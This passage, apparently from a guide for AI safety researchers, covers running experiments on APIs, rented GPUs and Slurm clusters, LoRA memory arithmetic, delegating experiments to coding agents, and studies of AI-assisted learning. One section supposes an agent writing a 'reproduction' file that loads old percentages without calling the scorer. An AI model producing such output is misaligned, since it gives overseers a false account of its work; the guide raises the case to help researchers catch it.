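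Saving the commit takes a line or two of code, so it makes sense in both modes. Palisade Research, another safety organisation, tells staff in its starting repository, *template*, to always log experiments that are still in progress. Other overhead can wait, and Jun Shern Chan suggests that a weekend project may need less of it. Chan's published workflow is meant for teams of fewer than five people and projects of several months.

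Running many experiments also produces false successes. Perez says the fifth or even the twentieth idea on a list may be the first that works. If twenty ideas all do nothing, and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing a statistical test by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰). A team that has recorded nineteen failures knows to repeat the twentieth experiment with new seeds and new test questions before believing its result.

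Perez's criteria can conflict. He tells people to count any experiment they learn from as a win, even if it fails, which gives them less reason to hide a failure. But he also describes a strong collaborator as someone who can make a number go up when they try to. A junior researcher who hopes for a reference may pay more attention to the second criterion. Apollo Research asks for both qualities in *We're hiring*: "rapid experimentation" from everyone and rigorous experiments from technical staff.

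The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda shared Hughes and Perez's guide with the people he mentors. He commented under the guide that much of it, but not all, applies to their work. Their experiments often take minutes or seconds, and almost an entire project may stay in de-risk mode. The 16-hour limit hardly matters at that pace, and researchers who wait for extended project mode before keeping proper records might never keep them. Someone who runs dozens of experiments in an afternoon can't write a page about each, so the program has to save the settings and outputs automatically. Nanda agreed with Perez that working fast is extremely important.

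## Running experiments on model APIs, rented GPUs and clusters

The machine that runs an experiment also affects how long an engineer waits for the result. Safety researchers mostly send requests to a model on a company's servers through an API, rent a machine with one or more GPUs by the hour, or submit jobs to a cluster shared with other groups. Hughes and Perez give plenty of advice on the first two options but very little on the third.

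The research question usually determines whether a project needs an API, rented GPUs or a cluster. Evaluations, which test how a model behaves, need only its inputs and outputs, so an API is usually enough. Interpretability researchers need the numbers inside the model, which companies don't normally provide, so they load an open model onto one or a few GPUs. Research on training can take anything from one GPU to a large part of a cluster. Some projects use both a cluster and APIs. For *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the non-profit Geodesic Research used Isambard-AI, a cluster at the University of Bristol, and used API credits from OpenAI and Anthropic to generate training text and score answers.

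### Ten thousand calls to a hosted model

Suppose a team wants to send 10,000 questions to a hosted model, and each answer takes 3 seconds. A program that waits for each answer before sending the next question needs 8 hours 20 minutes, and the engineer's computer does almost nothing in that time. If the program keeps 200 requests in flight (sent but not yet answered), the same work takes 10,000 ÷ 200 × 3 = 150 seconds, or two and a half minutes.

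Python's standard library includes `asyncio` for this purpose. The programmer writes `await` wherever a function has to wait, and the program works on another function until the answer arrives. `asyncio.gather` starts many such functions together and returns their results in the original order. A semaphore is a counter that limits how many functions can proceed at once, in this case to 200.

A commenter on Hughes and Perez's guide says a common mistake is to put `await` inside an ordinary `for` loop. The program then waits for each answer before sending the next question, so it still takes 8 hours 20 minutes. The output is correct, so the long running time is the only sign of the mistake.

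Threads are an older alternative to `asyncio` for running several tasks at once, and either can handle 50 simultaneous requests. Thousands can be too many for threads, because the operating system manages each thread separately and each one takes up memory. One reader switched to `asyncio` when a program with thousands of slow requests couldn't start any more threads. Python manages `asyncio` tasks itself within a single thread, so a program can have tens of thousands of them.

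Providers also limit how many requests and tokens a customer can send each minute. Keeping 200 requests in flight, at 3 seconds each, means sending 4,000 a minute, so the two-and-a-half-minute estimate holds only if the limit is at least that high. The number of requests worth having in flight is the permitted rate multiplied by the time per answer. At 1,000 requests a minute, that is 50, and the run takes 10 minutes even if the engineer adds more. The run may reach the token limit first. If each question and answer together use 1,500 tokens, the run uses 15 million, which takes seven and a half minutes at 2 million a minute.

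Some API calls fail because the provider is overloaded or the connection drops. A program can retry them after 1 second, then 2, 4 and 8, adding a random amount to each wait so that the failed calls aren't all retried at once. If 2 per cent of calls fail at random, about 200 out of 10,000 will fail the first time, about 4 will fail twice, and a third failure is unlikely. Retrying won't fix a faulty request, such as a prompt longer than the model accepts, so the program should report those errors and move on.

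Calls that never succeed can bias the result if the program leaves them out without reporting it. For example, a model might comply with 100 of 1,000 harmful requests, but the provider's safety filter blocks 60 of those 100 answers and returns errors instead. A program that ignores errors then counts 40 harmful answers out of 940 and reports a compliance rate of 4.3 per cent rather than 10 per cent. Printing the number of failed calls next to every score makes this much easier to notice.

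A cache is a store of saved answers. The commenter who warned about `for` loops writes each answer to its own file, which takes a few lines of code. Before sending a request, the program checks for a file with the matching name. That name has to depend on everything that could change the answer, including the model, the full prompt and the sampling settings. It also needs a sample number if the team asks the same question more than once. Schreiber and Goldstein had each model complete 240 sentences three times. With a cache that ignored the sample number, a rerun could have used the same completion all three times, so only 240 of each model's 720 answers would have been separate samples.

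Providers have another kind of cache. When requests begin with the same long text, the provider can reuse its processing of that text, usually at a lower price. The commenter advises sending such requests within five minutes of one another, before the cache expires.

For overnight experiments, Hughes and Perez prefer the batch APIs of OpenAI and Anthropic, which take a large set of requests at once and return the answers later. Batches cost less and have higher throughput, but each can take hours, so they are a poor fit for experiments whose steps depend on one another. If one model writes the questions, a second answers them and a third scores the answers, the engineer has to wait for three batches in a row.

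Inspect and the shared library that Hughes and Perez released with their guide can both manage concurrency and caching. A learner who first writes a small version of this code will find it easier to tell whether a slow run comes from a rate limit, failed calls or a misplaced `await`.

### Working on a rented machine

Some services host open models behind an API, so customers don't have to manage a GPU. Hugging Face's dedicated endpoints, for example, run a model the customer chooses, add copies when demand rises and shut down after 15 minutes without requests. They can also return token probabilities. An engineer generally needs direct access to the GPU to change a model's activations as it runs or to use unusual training code.

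Engineers connect to a rented machine over SSH, an encrypted connection for running commands on another computer. Beginners often edit the code on their laptop, push it to GitHub, pull it onto the rented machine, find a mistake and start again. Hughes and Perez call this inefficient and instead use an extension for the VS Code editor that opens the remote files directly, so they can fix and test the code where it runs and push only the finished change. Editing on the remote machine makes it easy to start a long run from uncommitted code.

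If the connection drops, the machine may stop any program the engineer started in that session. Programs inside tmux keep running, and the engineer can reconnect later to the same screen. Hughes and Perez often run experiments in many tmux panes overnight. But tmux can't protect a run when the machine shuts down, and renters often lose the data on its disk when they give up the machine. A network drive is separate storage that they can attach to their next machine, and collaborators can attach it to theirs. Without one, they have to download a model's weights again for each new machine. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 GB at two bytes each, so downloading them at 100 MB a second takes about 23 minutes.

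Hughes and Perez chose RunPod over other GPU rental companies partly for its network drives. They also found it reliable, and cheaper than Google's and Microsoft's clouds, and had heard that two rivals were less reliable. Their comparison dates from January 2025 and is partly hearsay, so anyone renting now would need a newer one.

Rental companies charge for idle machines too. Eight GPUs left on from 6 p.m. on Friday until 9 a.m. on Monday use 504 GPU-hours, more than the 442 that Rahtz needed for his whole reimplementation project.

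Hughes and Perez advise engineers who generate text on their own GPU to use vLLM, a program that serves open models. One commenter says Hugging Face's standard generation function can be 30 times slower than specialised programs like vLLM. The difference is mostly due to the time the GPU spends reading memory. To produce one token, it has to read all the model's weights, which are 14 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model. An A100, a common NVIDIA GPU for this work, reads about 2,000 GB a second, so it can add at most about 140 tokens a second to a single text. But it can use each reading of the weights to extend many texts at once.

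A simple batch can leave most of those places empty. If seven of eight answers end after 100 tokens and one after 800, the GPU runs for 800 steps, and 77 per cent of the places are empty over the course of the run. vLLM gives each place to a new request as soon as an answer ends. It also wastes less memory. The model stores keys and values for every token in a text so that later tokens can attend to them. In Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, these take up about half a megabyte per token. If a program reserves memory for the longest possible text, 4,096 tokens, about 30 texts fit beside the weights on an 80 GB GPU. vLLM allocates memory in small blocks as each text grows, so about 60 texts fit if each is 2,000 tokens long.

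vLLM can accept requests in the same format as OpenAI's API, so an engineer who has written concurrent code for a hosted model can point it at their own machine with few changes.

### Seven billion parameters on one GPU

Training takes far more memory than generating text. Most people fine-tune language models with Adam, a refinement of the simple training step. For each parameter, Adam stores a running average of the gradient, *m*, and of its square, *v*. Apart from two small corrections, the step is θ → θ − η*m*/√*v*. Dividing by √*v* keeps steps similar in size for parameters with large and small gradients.

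In mixed-precision training, the GPU does most calculations with 16-bit numbers because they are faster, but keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights so that rounding doesn't wipe out small updates. Each parameter therefore needs:

- 2 bytes for the 16-bit weight
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for the 32-bit copy
- 8 bytes for Adam's two averages, at 4 bytes each.

At 16 bytes per parameter, training a model with 7 billion parameters takes 112 GB of memory, more than the 80 GB on the largest A100. This excludes activations, the intermediate results stored for working backwards through the network, which grow with the batch size and the length of the texts.

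LoRA avoids most of this memory use. The engineer freezes each original weight matrix *W*, which then needs no stored gradients, 32-bit copies or Adam averages, and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, so the layer uses *W* + *BA*. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million parameters. At rank 16, *B* is 4,096 by 16 and *A* is 16 by 4,096, which makes 131,072 parameters, less than 1 per cent as many. *B* starts at zero, so the model behaves as before until training begins.

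An example in *AI & Machine Learning*, part of Caltech's cluster documentation, applies rank-16 LoRA adapters to two matrices in each layer of a 7-billion-parameter model. In a model with Llama 2's dimensions, the adapters have 8.4 million trainable parameters, which take up 0.13 GB at 16 bytes each.

The frozen weights now take up nearly all the memory, and quantisation shrinks them by storing each one with fewer bits. Four bits can represent 16 values. If these are evenly spaced between −1 and 1, a weight of 0.37 is rounded to 0.33. To reduce this error, programs store a scale for each small block of weights and often space the values unevenly. Caltech's example uses 8-bit weights, and Hughes and Perez recommend unsloth, a library that supports 4-bit weights.

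| Method | 7 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 112 GB | 1,120 GB |
| LoRA, 16-bit weights | 14.1 GB | 140.5 GB |
| LoRA, 8-bit weights | 7.1 GB | 70.5 GB |
| LoRA, 4-bit weights | 3.6 GB | 35.5 GB |

These figures also leave out activations and the scales for quantised weights. Even so, 4-bit LoRA can fit a 70-billion-parameter model on one large GPU, whereas full fine-tuning would need at least 14.

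If the activations still don't fit, the engineer can split a batch of 128 into eight parts of 16. PyTorch adds up gradients until the programmer clears them, so the program can run the parts one by one, dividing each part's loss by eight, and update the parameters after the last part. The result is nearly the same as for the full batch, but the GPU never has to store activations for more than 16 examples at a time.

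Using LoRA to save memory may also change the behavior a team is studying. In one set of experiments on insecure code, misalignment peaked at ranks of around 50 and was less pronounced at lower and higher ranks. A team that chooses a rank only because it fits the GPU should try at least one other before generalizing about fine-tuning.

It is often better to start with a smaller model. Full fine-tuning of a model with 1 billion parameters takes 16 GB of memory before activations. The commenter on Hughes and Perez's guide often gets a useful signal within minutes from a model of this size, using one GPU and a plain PyTorch loop. They usually try several learning rates, such as 0.00001, 0.00003, 0.0001 and 0.0003, and want at least 1,000 training examples before giving up on an idea.

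### Waiting in a cluster's queue

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, provides a free cluster for machine learning safety research. It has 256 A100 GPUs, according to the organisation's *Compute Cluster*. By the end of 2024, about 350 researchers had used it and produced 109 papers (Center for AI Safety, 2024). It appears to be still running, since the organisation's documentation in July 2026 included *How to Set Up Claude Code on the Cluster (CCCCC)*, a guide to using Anthropic's coding agent there.

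Users log in over SSH to a login node, a machine that they all share and must not use for heavy work. The GPUs are in other machines, the compute nodes, with eight in each. Slurm, an open-source scheduler, decides whose job runs on which node and when. An engineer can ask it for an interactive session with one GPU and type commands there, which is the best way to find mistakes. Once the program works, they write a job script and leave it in the queue. A script for three training runs with different seeds might look like this:

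```
#!/bin/bash
#SBATCH --partition=cais
#SBATCH --gres=gpu:1
#SBATCH --time=20:00:00
#SBATCH --array=1-3
python train.py --seed $SLURM_ARRAY_TASK_ID
```

Lines that begin with `#SBATCH` are requests to the scheduler. The partition is the group of machines to use, and the next two lines request one GPU for up to 20 hours. The array line creates three jobs, which Slurm numbers 1 to 3, and the last line uses each job's number as its seed. NCSA's *Running Jobs*, the documentation for the DeltaAI cluster at the University of Illinois, recommends arrays for sets of similar jobs.

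The engineer submits the script to Slurm with `sbatch`. Each job is pending until a GPU is free, then running, and finally completed or failed. Slurm saves the program's printed output to a file. It marks a job as completed if the program ended without reporting an error, even if the run trained on the wrong data.

The Center for AI Safety's *What is Slurm?* explains that a job's place in the queue on this cluster depends on its size, how long it has waited and how much its owner's group has used recently. Asking for more GPUs than a job needs uses up the group's share faster, so its members' later jobs wait longer. Asking for too much time can also delay a job, because Slurm can fit a small job into a gap while a larger one waits for enough GPUs to become free. A two-hour job can run at once in a three-hour gap, but the same job with a 20-hour request has to wait.

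Slurm stops a job that reaches its time limit. The Center for AI Safety's *New Project Approval Form* limits jobs to 48 hours without special permission, though the rules may have changed since. Under that limit, a 100-hour training run would need at least three jobs, with later jobs resuming from the previous job's last checkpoint.

To resume training as if it had never stopped, the program has to restore the weights, Adam's averages, the step number, the learning-rate schedule, its position in the data and the state of the random-number generators. If it restores the weights but starts the data again from the beginning, the model trains twice on the early examples and may never reach the later ones. For full fine-tuning of 7 billion parameters, the 32-bit weights and the averages take up 84 GB per checkpoint. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Compute Cluster Resources and Documentation*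 gives 500 GB as each user's default storage, which is enough for five of these checkpoints. With the small LoRA set-up above, everything that changes takes up about 0.1 GB, so saving every few steps is practical.

### Copies and shards

The simplest way to train on several GPUs is data-parallel training. Each GPU holds a complete copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. With a batch of 256 and four GPUs, each GPU processes 64 examples and calculates a gradient. The GPUs then average their gradients and all make the same update, so the copies remain identical.

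Averaging loss across GPUs can give the wrong result when texts differ in length. If one GPU has 100 tokens with an average loss of 2 and another has 300 tokens with an average loss of 4, the average of the two is 3, but the average over all 400 tokens is 3.5. A program that gives each GPU equal weight counts each token in the shorter batch three times as much as each token in the longer one. The model still trains, and the engineer may see only that results on two GPUs differ slightly from results on one.

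Data-parallel training makes a run faster without reducing the memory each GPU needs. Full fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model this way takes 112 GB on every GPU, so it doesn't fit on 80 GB GPUs. Sharded training divides the weights, gradients and Adam averages among the GPUs, so each of eight GPUs holds 14 GB. The GPUs send one another their pieces of a layer's weights before computing that layer, then discard the pieces they received. Sharding takes more communication, so engineers generally use data-parallel training unless the model doesn't fit on one GPU.

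By the same calculation, full fine-tuning of DeepSeek-V3.1's 671 billion parameters would take 10.7 terabytes of GPU memory, not counting activations. One run would need at least 135 of the Center for AI Safety's 256 GPUs. Schreiber and Goldstein used LoRA instead of full fine-tuning.

Distributed programs can fail in ways that single-process programs don't, such as when one process waits forever for a message from another that has crashed. The Center for AI Safety's older documentation includes a data-parallel test that trains a 165-parameter neural network on 16 GPUs across two nodes. It shows whether all 16 processes can start, connect to one another and complete a training step. An engineer who runs a test this small first can rule out the network between the machines before looking for a fault in the model.

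### Why the roadmaps teach so little of this

Neither Mukobi's ladder nor the other roadmaps up to 2022 teach this skill step by step. Cost is one reason, since a 48-hour job on eight GPUs uses 384 GPU-hours and a beginner's first attempt will probably fail. Learners can do most of what the ladder teaches on a laptop or one free GPU, without renting anything.

Access to a cluster is harder to buy than API use or rented GPUs, and a person studying alone has no obvious way to get onto the Center for AI Safety's cluster. The center's page, in a copy from September 2025, limits new outside applications to researchers with AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. Its earlier *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster* described the scheme as primarily for professors. Others can join through an approved project's principal investigator, who under the older rules could initially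 add up to four collaborators. Those rules also gave limited access to people on training programmes.

Most other routes also begin with an institution or a competitive application. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* relied on access granted by UK AISI. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) used two clusters at Carnegie Mellon University and DeltaAI, which it reached through ACCESS, a programme supported by the US National Science Foundation. Schmidt Sciences offered computing, engineering help and API credits in *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*. Individuals could apply, but the call lists grants of up to $1 million or more for projects of one to three years, far beyond a learner's exercise. Anthropic's safety fellowship is closer to a beginner's level, though fellows must first pass a selection process. The funding-tracking website Granted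 puts the fellowship's computing budget at roughly $60,000 per fellow for four months.

Instructions for particular machines also go out of date quickly. The Center for AI Safety's pages use different names for the partitions on its cluster. *GPU jobs* uses `compute`, the guide to Claude Code uses `cais`, and the older documentation uses `interactive` and `single`. If a learner copied a script from the wrong page, the cluster could reject it before it reached the queue.

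The underlying tools have lasted better. In 2026 the Center for AI Safety still told its users to work over SSH and keep their sessions in tmux, as Hughes and Perez had advised. Its *How to connect with VSCode* recommends the same kind of remote editing. Slurm is still gaining users. It replaced an older program, LSF, as the main scheduler on NC State University's cluster on 17 August 2026, according to the university's *Submit batch jobs to run applications on compute nodes*.

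Coding assistants have changed much faster. Hughes and Perez treated Cursor as essential in January 2025, when one reader of their guide was still on the waiting list for Claude Code. The Center for AI Safety now gives Claude Code a file with the cluster's rules, so a user who asks for a script to train a model on two GPUs for about six hours can get one with the right partition names. The center also asks users to report the agent's mistakes, such as trying to train on the login node, and adds them to a shared list. Learners therefore have less need to memorise Slurm commands, but they still have to know whether two GPUs are enough and whether the job will finish in six hours.

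Even people on a selective course may not get much practice with these tools. A recent ARENA graduate commented on Hughes and Perez's guide that one day of exercises would be worthwhile, because participants would remember the tools instead of rediscovering them under pressure.

Learners can practise a lot without a cluster. To learn concurrency, they can replace the model with a function that waits three seconds and returns a fixed answer, then check that 10,000 calls finish in about two and a half minutes. They can make one call in fifty fail to test the retries, and stop the program halfway to test the cache. PyTorch can also run several data-parallel processes on a laptop's processor, slowly but with the same averaging of gradients. An hour on a rented machine with two GPUs is enough to compare their memory estimate with what the GPUs actually use, interrupt a small training run and check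 that it resumes correctly from its checkpoint.

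## Roadmaps written since coding agents became common

When Mukobi published his roadmap in 2022, he could assume that learners would write most of their own code. During 2025, open-source developers increasingly adopted coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Later roadmap writers had to decide which skills people still need to be able to use without an agent, and they kept most of the old syllabus.

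| Written by | Keeps from older guides | Adds | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A data scientist new to the field, 2025 | Python, PyTorch, Git, mathematics, a network written by hand, reproducing papers | Experiment tracking, managing GPU memory, fixing GPU errors | Writing code with AI |
| An engineer in Christchurch, New Zealand | Python, PyTorch, Git, linear algebra, GPT-2 from scratch, replicating a paper | Docker, Inspect, TransformerLens | Levels, and hours for each stage |
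| Neel Nanda, September 2025 | A transformer from scratch | Language models as tutors and coding partners | Long study before the first project |
| A researcher who works through Claude Code, 2026 | Git, small units of work that someone reviews | Agents that run whole experiments | Any syllabus |

A data scientist wrote *An Outsider's Roadmap into AI Safety Research (2025)* one month into a career change, while still in the early phases of the plan. The guide fills two gaps in Mukobi's ladder. It lists experiment tracking as a basic skill alongside Git and testing, though without an exercise, and it sets a checkpoint for debugging, which is being able to work out why a training run is failing from its loss curve and the size of its gradients. As a sign of readiness for research, it repeats the DeepMind rule of thumb that Rogers-Smith passed on in 2022. The guide doesn't cover writing code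 with AI, although the author used Claude to edit the post. A moderator on LessWrong, where it appeared, called it borderline under the site's policy on text written by language models.

The Christchurch engineer's guide, which starts with safety, dates from November 2025 or later, because it uses the name that the funder Open Philanthropy took that month, Coefficient Giving. After safety it has no fixed order, because the engineer thinks the necessary skills depend on the problem. The engineer advises learning Inspect to build evaluations and TransformerLens to study the inside of a model. Docker also comes up a lot, according to the engineer. It packages a program with the software it needs so that it runs the same way on another machine. The engineer notes that people now write code with language models all the time, but advises being able to code without one because of coding interviews.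 Readers are told to expect learning and job hunting to take about a year.

Nanda advises newcomers to interpretability to spend at most a month on the basics, then a few weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, before moving on to longer ones. He still wants them to write a transformer from scratch and to learn the field's main techniques well enough to implement them on the smallest GPT-2 model.

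One of his exercises shows how small such code can be. The learner has a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs them through GPT-2, and records the activations at a middle layer. Subtracting the average for the sad prompts from the average for the happy ones gives a list of numbers called a steering vector, *v*. While GPT-2 writes new text, the program replaces each activation *h* at that layer with *h* + *v*, and another model rates how happy the text is. If the code works, the ratings should go up. A careful learner would also test a random vector of the same length in place of *v*, which shouldn't raise the ratings.

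In 2025, Nanda told Wiblin, who hosts 80,000 Hours' podcast, that people entering a field without using language models are making a mistake, though he didn't mean they should use them blindly. He suggests giving the model the paper or the library's source code, and comparing two answers to the same question. He also has learners explain a technique in their own words and ask the model what is wrong with the explanation. Because models tend to flatter, he advises telling the model that somebody else wrote it. He found one group of his MATS participants much better than the group six months earlier, and attributed a good part of the improvement to better models. But he has no comparison group, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

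### Handing a whole experiment to an agent

By 2026 some researchers were giving agents entire experiments to run. One of them, who mostly uses Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, has described the routine in detail. For example, the routine could be used to test the earlier question of whether a model refuses more reliably when its training examples explain each refusal.

1. The researcher puts the idea, however rough, into a Slack channel that works as a lab notebook and that the agent can read. They then turn it into a concrete experiment, sometimes with the agent's help. Here that means two training sets, three seeds for each, and one scorer.
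2. They start an agent with all the background it needs. The agent makes a separate working copy of the code, so that other agents can't overwrite its files, and lists its tasks. It then runs the experiment on a rented GPU while the researcher does something else.
3. The agent returns a short report about one main result. The researcher wants the result first, then enough of the method to understand it, and the interpretation last.
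4. The researcher looks for major mistakes. If the experiment is complicated, they ask for a single file that reproduces the main result, read it from top to bottom and run it.
5. They edit the report until it matches what they believe, and add it to a collection that they and later agents can consult.

Reviewing the agent's work takes more of the researcher's time than anything else. Since most of their experiments are exploratory, they don't fully check a result until other work depends on it. This is the same trade-off as in Hughes and Perez's de-risk mode, and it has the same weakness. Once a report is in the collection, the next agent can build on it before anyone decides it needs checking.

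To make delegation safer, the researcher built a tool that requires all experiment code to give the same output for the same settings, resume interrupted runs without repeating finished work, and record in every saved file how it was made. Such a record would have exposed the change of scorer in the refusal experiment.

The single file would probably have exposed it too, because the false improvement disappears when the same scorer marks both versions of the model. But an agent might save time by writing a file that loads the old percentages and plots them. That file would run without errors and reproduce the false result. The researcher would need some idea of what the code should contain to notice that it never calls the scorer.

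### The argument about writing code by hand

People who would let learners skip writing most code by hand point to how quickly agents are taking over implementation. Learners who don't memorise PyTorch functions have more time to choose experiments and read results. BlueDot's advice on short projects and the success of Mukobi's friend at MATS both support this view, as do Anthropic's own figures. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2021 to 2024. However, it sells the agent they used, and nobody outside the company has audited the count. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output at Anthropic. His calculation assumes that each line of code is as good as before and that the code is no more verbose,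 and others at METR disagree with him.

The opposing argument is that people can't check code they couldn't have written. This matters more in safety research because so many of its faults raise no error. Learners who never struggle with such faults themselves may not recognise them in an agent's work, and would then approve results they have no way to question.

The second argument treats writing and checking as one skill, but they may be separate, since editors can find faults in books they couldn't have written. The first argument assumes that judgement about experiments grows without practice at building them. Neither side can point to a trial with people learning safety research, but several studies test parts of their claims.

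### Agents alone with a research question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested how much of a research project agents could do by themselves. They took a central question from each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, rented GPUs and web access. Each had to write a paper, which an author of the original paper then reviewed.

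One question, from a team that included UK AISI researchers, was about the personas that language models take on and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when new data has drifted from the data previously given to a model that makes predictions from tables.

The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code to reproduce every result. In one run, four rented GPU machines kept crashing until the agent discovered that a system directory was missing and fixed the problem. The team patched a bug in the software around the agents, supplied passwords, extended the deadline and asked for a more readable draft. Nine of the 11 colleagues who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

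The reviewers nevertheless gave the papers 2 (reject) and 1 (strong reject) out of 6. The persona agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent considered six approaches, tested them mostly on artificial shifts in the data, and ruled them all out within 14 hours. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. A second copy of the model reviewed the drafts and never recommended acceptance, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

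Some results were useful. The persona agent found that fine-tuning a model only on the style of misaligned answers did not produce broad misalignment, which is relevant to the effect Betley and colleagues reported. Kirgis and colleagues tried the data-drift question again with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. That agent found a real dataset to work on but used up its budget in just over two days and made many of the same mistakes.

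Two questions are a small sample. The reviewers had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers, and some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without people. They disclosed this and released the reviews and as much of the logs as they could. The result describes models from mid-2026, and they plan to test newer ones, including Opus 5 and Fable 5.

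No learners took part, so the study can't show what a novice should practise. It does weaken the case for spending months on skills like setting up a GPU environment, which the agents managed without help. They failed at choosing data, deciding when a negative result was convincing, and starting again after a bad plan. Novices tend to lack the same judgement, so a newcomer who accepted whatever the agent proposed could end up with the same kind of paper and might not see why reviewers rejected it.

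### Speed in a familiar codebase

In the best-known trial of AI-assisted programming, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced developers. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the repositories averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks and estimated how long they would take, and then a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each one. The developers completed 246 tasks, which averaged two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

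Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still estimated a cut of 20 per cent. If a task takes 100 minutes by hand and 119 with AI, a developer with that belief would think it takes almost 150 by hand.

A follow-up suggests that such a result can quickly become outdated. METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and the 47 new developers took an estimated 4 per cent less. Both estimates are consistent with no effect, because their uncertainty intervals extend to 9 per cent more time.

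METR calls the data unreliable and thinks the true speed-up is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had chosen not to submit some tasks. One avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 by hand. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may also have discouraged people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task took.

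Unlike the developers in the first trial, a newcomer to a safety team doesn't know the codebase. An agent that finds the right function might save them hours, while an expert would already know where to look. The newcomer would also be less likely to notice when the agent picked the wrong function. Neither trial measured learning. The finding that applies best to newcomers is that people misjudged how fast they were working, which suggests that learners should time a few tasks with and without AI before trusting their impression.

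### Fifty-two programmers and a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026) measured learning in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks in Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Trio does much the same job as `asyncio`. One task was to print a message every second while other functions ran, and the other was to retrieve records and handle missing ones. Half the participants could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write a full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

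People with the assistant scored 50 per cent on average, and those who coded by hand scored 67 per cent. The gap is about three-quarters of a standard deviation, so if scores followed a bell curve, the average person in the hand-coding group would have beaten about 77 per cent of the assistant group. The assistant group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

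The gap was largest on debugging questions and smallest on code-reading questions. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the group without AI learned to debug because they hit more errors and had to resolve them. The researchers hadn't planned the breakdown by question type, so it is weaker evidence than the overall gap. The quiz left out code writing and tested the skills someone needs to check an agent's work, which makes the trial more relevant to this dispute.

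Screen recordings showed six ways of using the assistant.

| What the person did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the assistant write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
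| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The twelve people in the last three rows averaged about 69 per cent, roughly the same as the group without AI, while the twelve in the first three averaged about 33. Two of the highest scorers hadn't written the code, which counts against the strict claim that nobody can understand code they haven't written. But the groups are tiny, and participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or better programmers to begin with.

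Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), a summary of the trial for general readers, describes the participants as "mostly junior", but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. The results therefore apply more to competent programmers learning a new tool than to beginners. Participants took the quiz straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what they remembered later. Anthropic expects coding agents to harm learning more than the chat assistant did, because they require even less of the user, but the trial didn't test agents. Tamkin works at Anthropic and Shen did the research as a fellow there, but the result runs against the company's commercial interest.

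Studies of other skills give some support. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews a trial with about 1,000 high-school pupils, in which a basic GPT-4 tutor raised scores on mathematics practice by 48 per cent but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17 per cent. In another trial in the review, 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI judged and guided them, and they improved by nearly one standard deviation on most measures. Participants in both trials practised with AI, but those in the second still had to do the work themselves.

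*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. A practice style associated with AI was correlated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those linked to the teams for two major international contests. The study is observational. The strongest programmers may use AI in ways that help them learn, or they might have improved anyway.

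### What to write and what to hand over

The evidence supports writing some code by hand, but far less than the older roadmaps required. The short pieces in Mukobi's levels 3 to 5, such as attention and the training loop, are still worth writing by hand. At level 6, a learner could reimplement the first paper by hand, have an agent write the others, and then compare each reimplementation with the paper and with published code. Making these comparisons is closer to the daily work of the researcher who uses Claude Code.

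BlueDot Impact suggests that experienced software engineers replicate a paper and change one variable, because getting messy research code to work shows their skill. An agent can now do much of that repair. To still practice debugging, learners can write down a suspected cause for each fault and a way to test it before asking the agent for a fix. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the people who kept pasting errors into the assistant were the slowest and scored the lowest.

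Learners can also practise checking code by asking an agent to put one silent mistake into a working training program, such as a loop that doesn't clear its gradients or a target stored with the wrong shape, and then finding it without help. The exercise takes a few minutes to set up and has a definite answer. It is closer to supervising an agent than a LeetCode puzzle is, though learners will still need the puzzles for interviews that don't allow AI.

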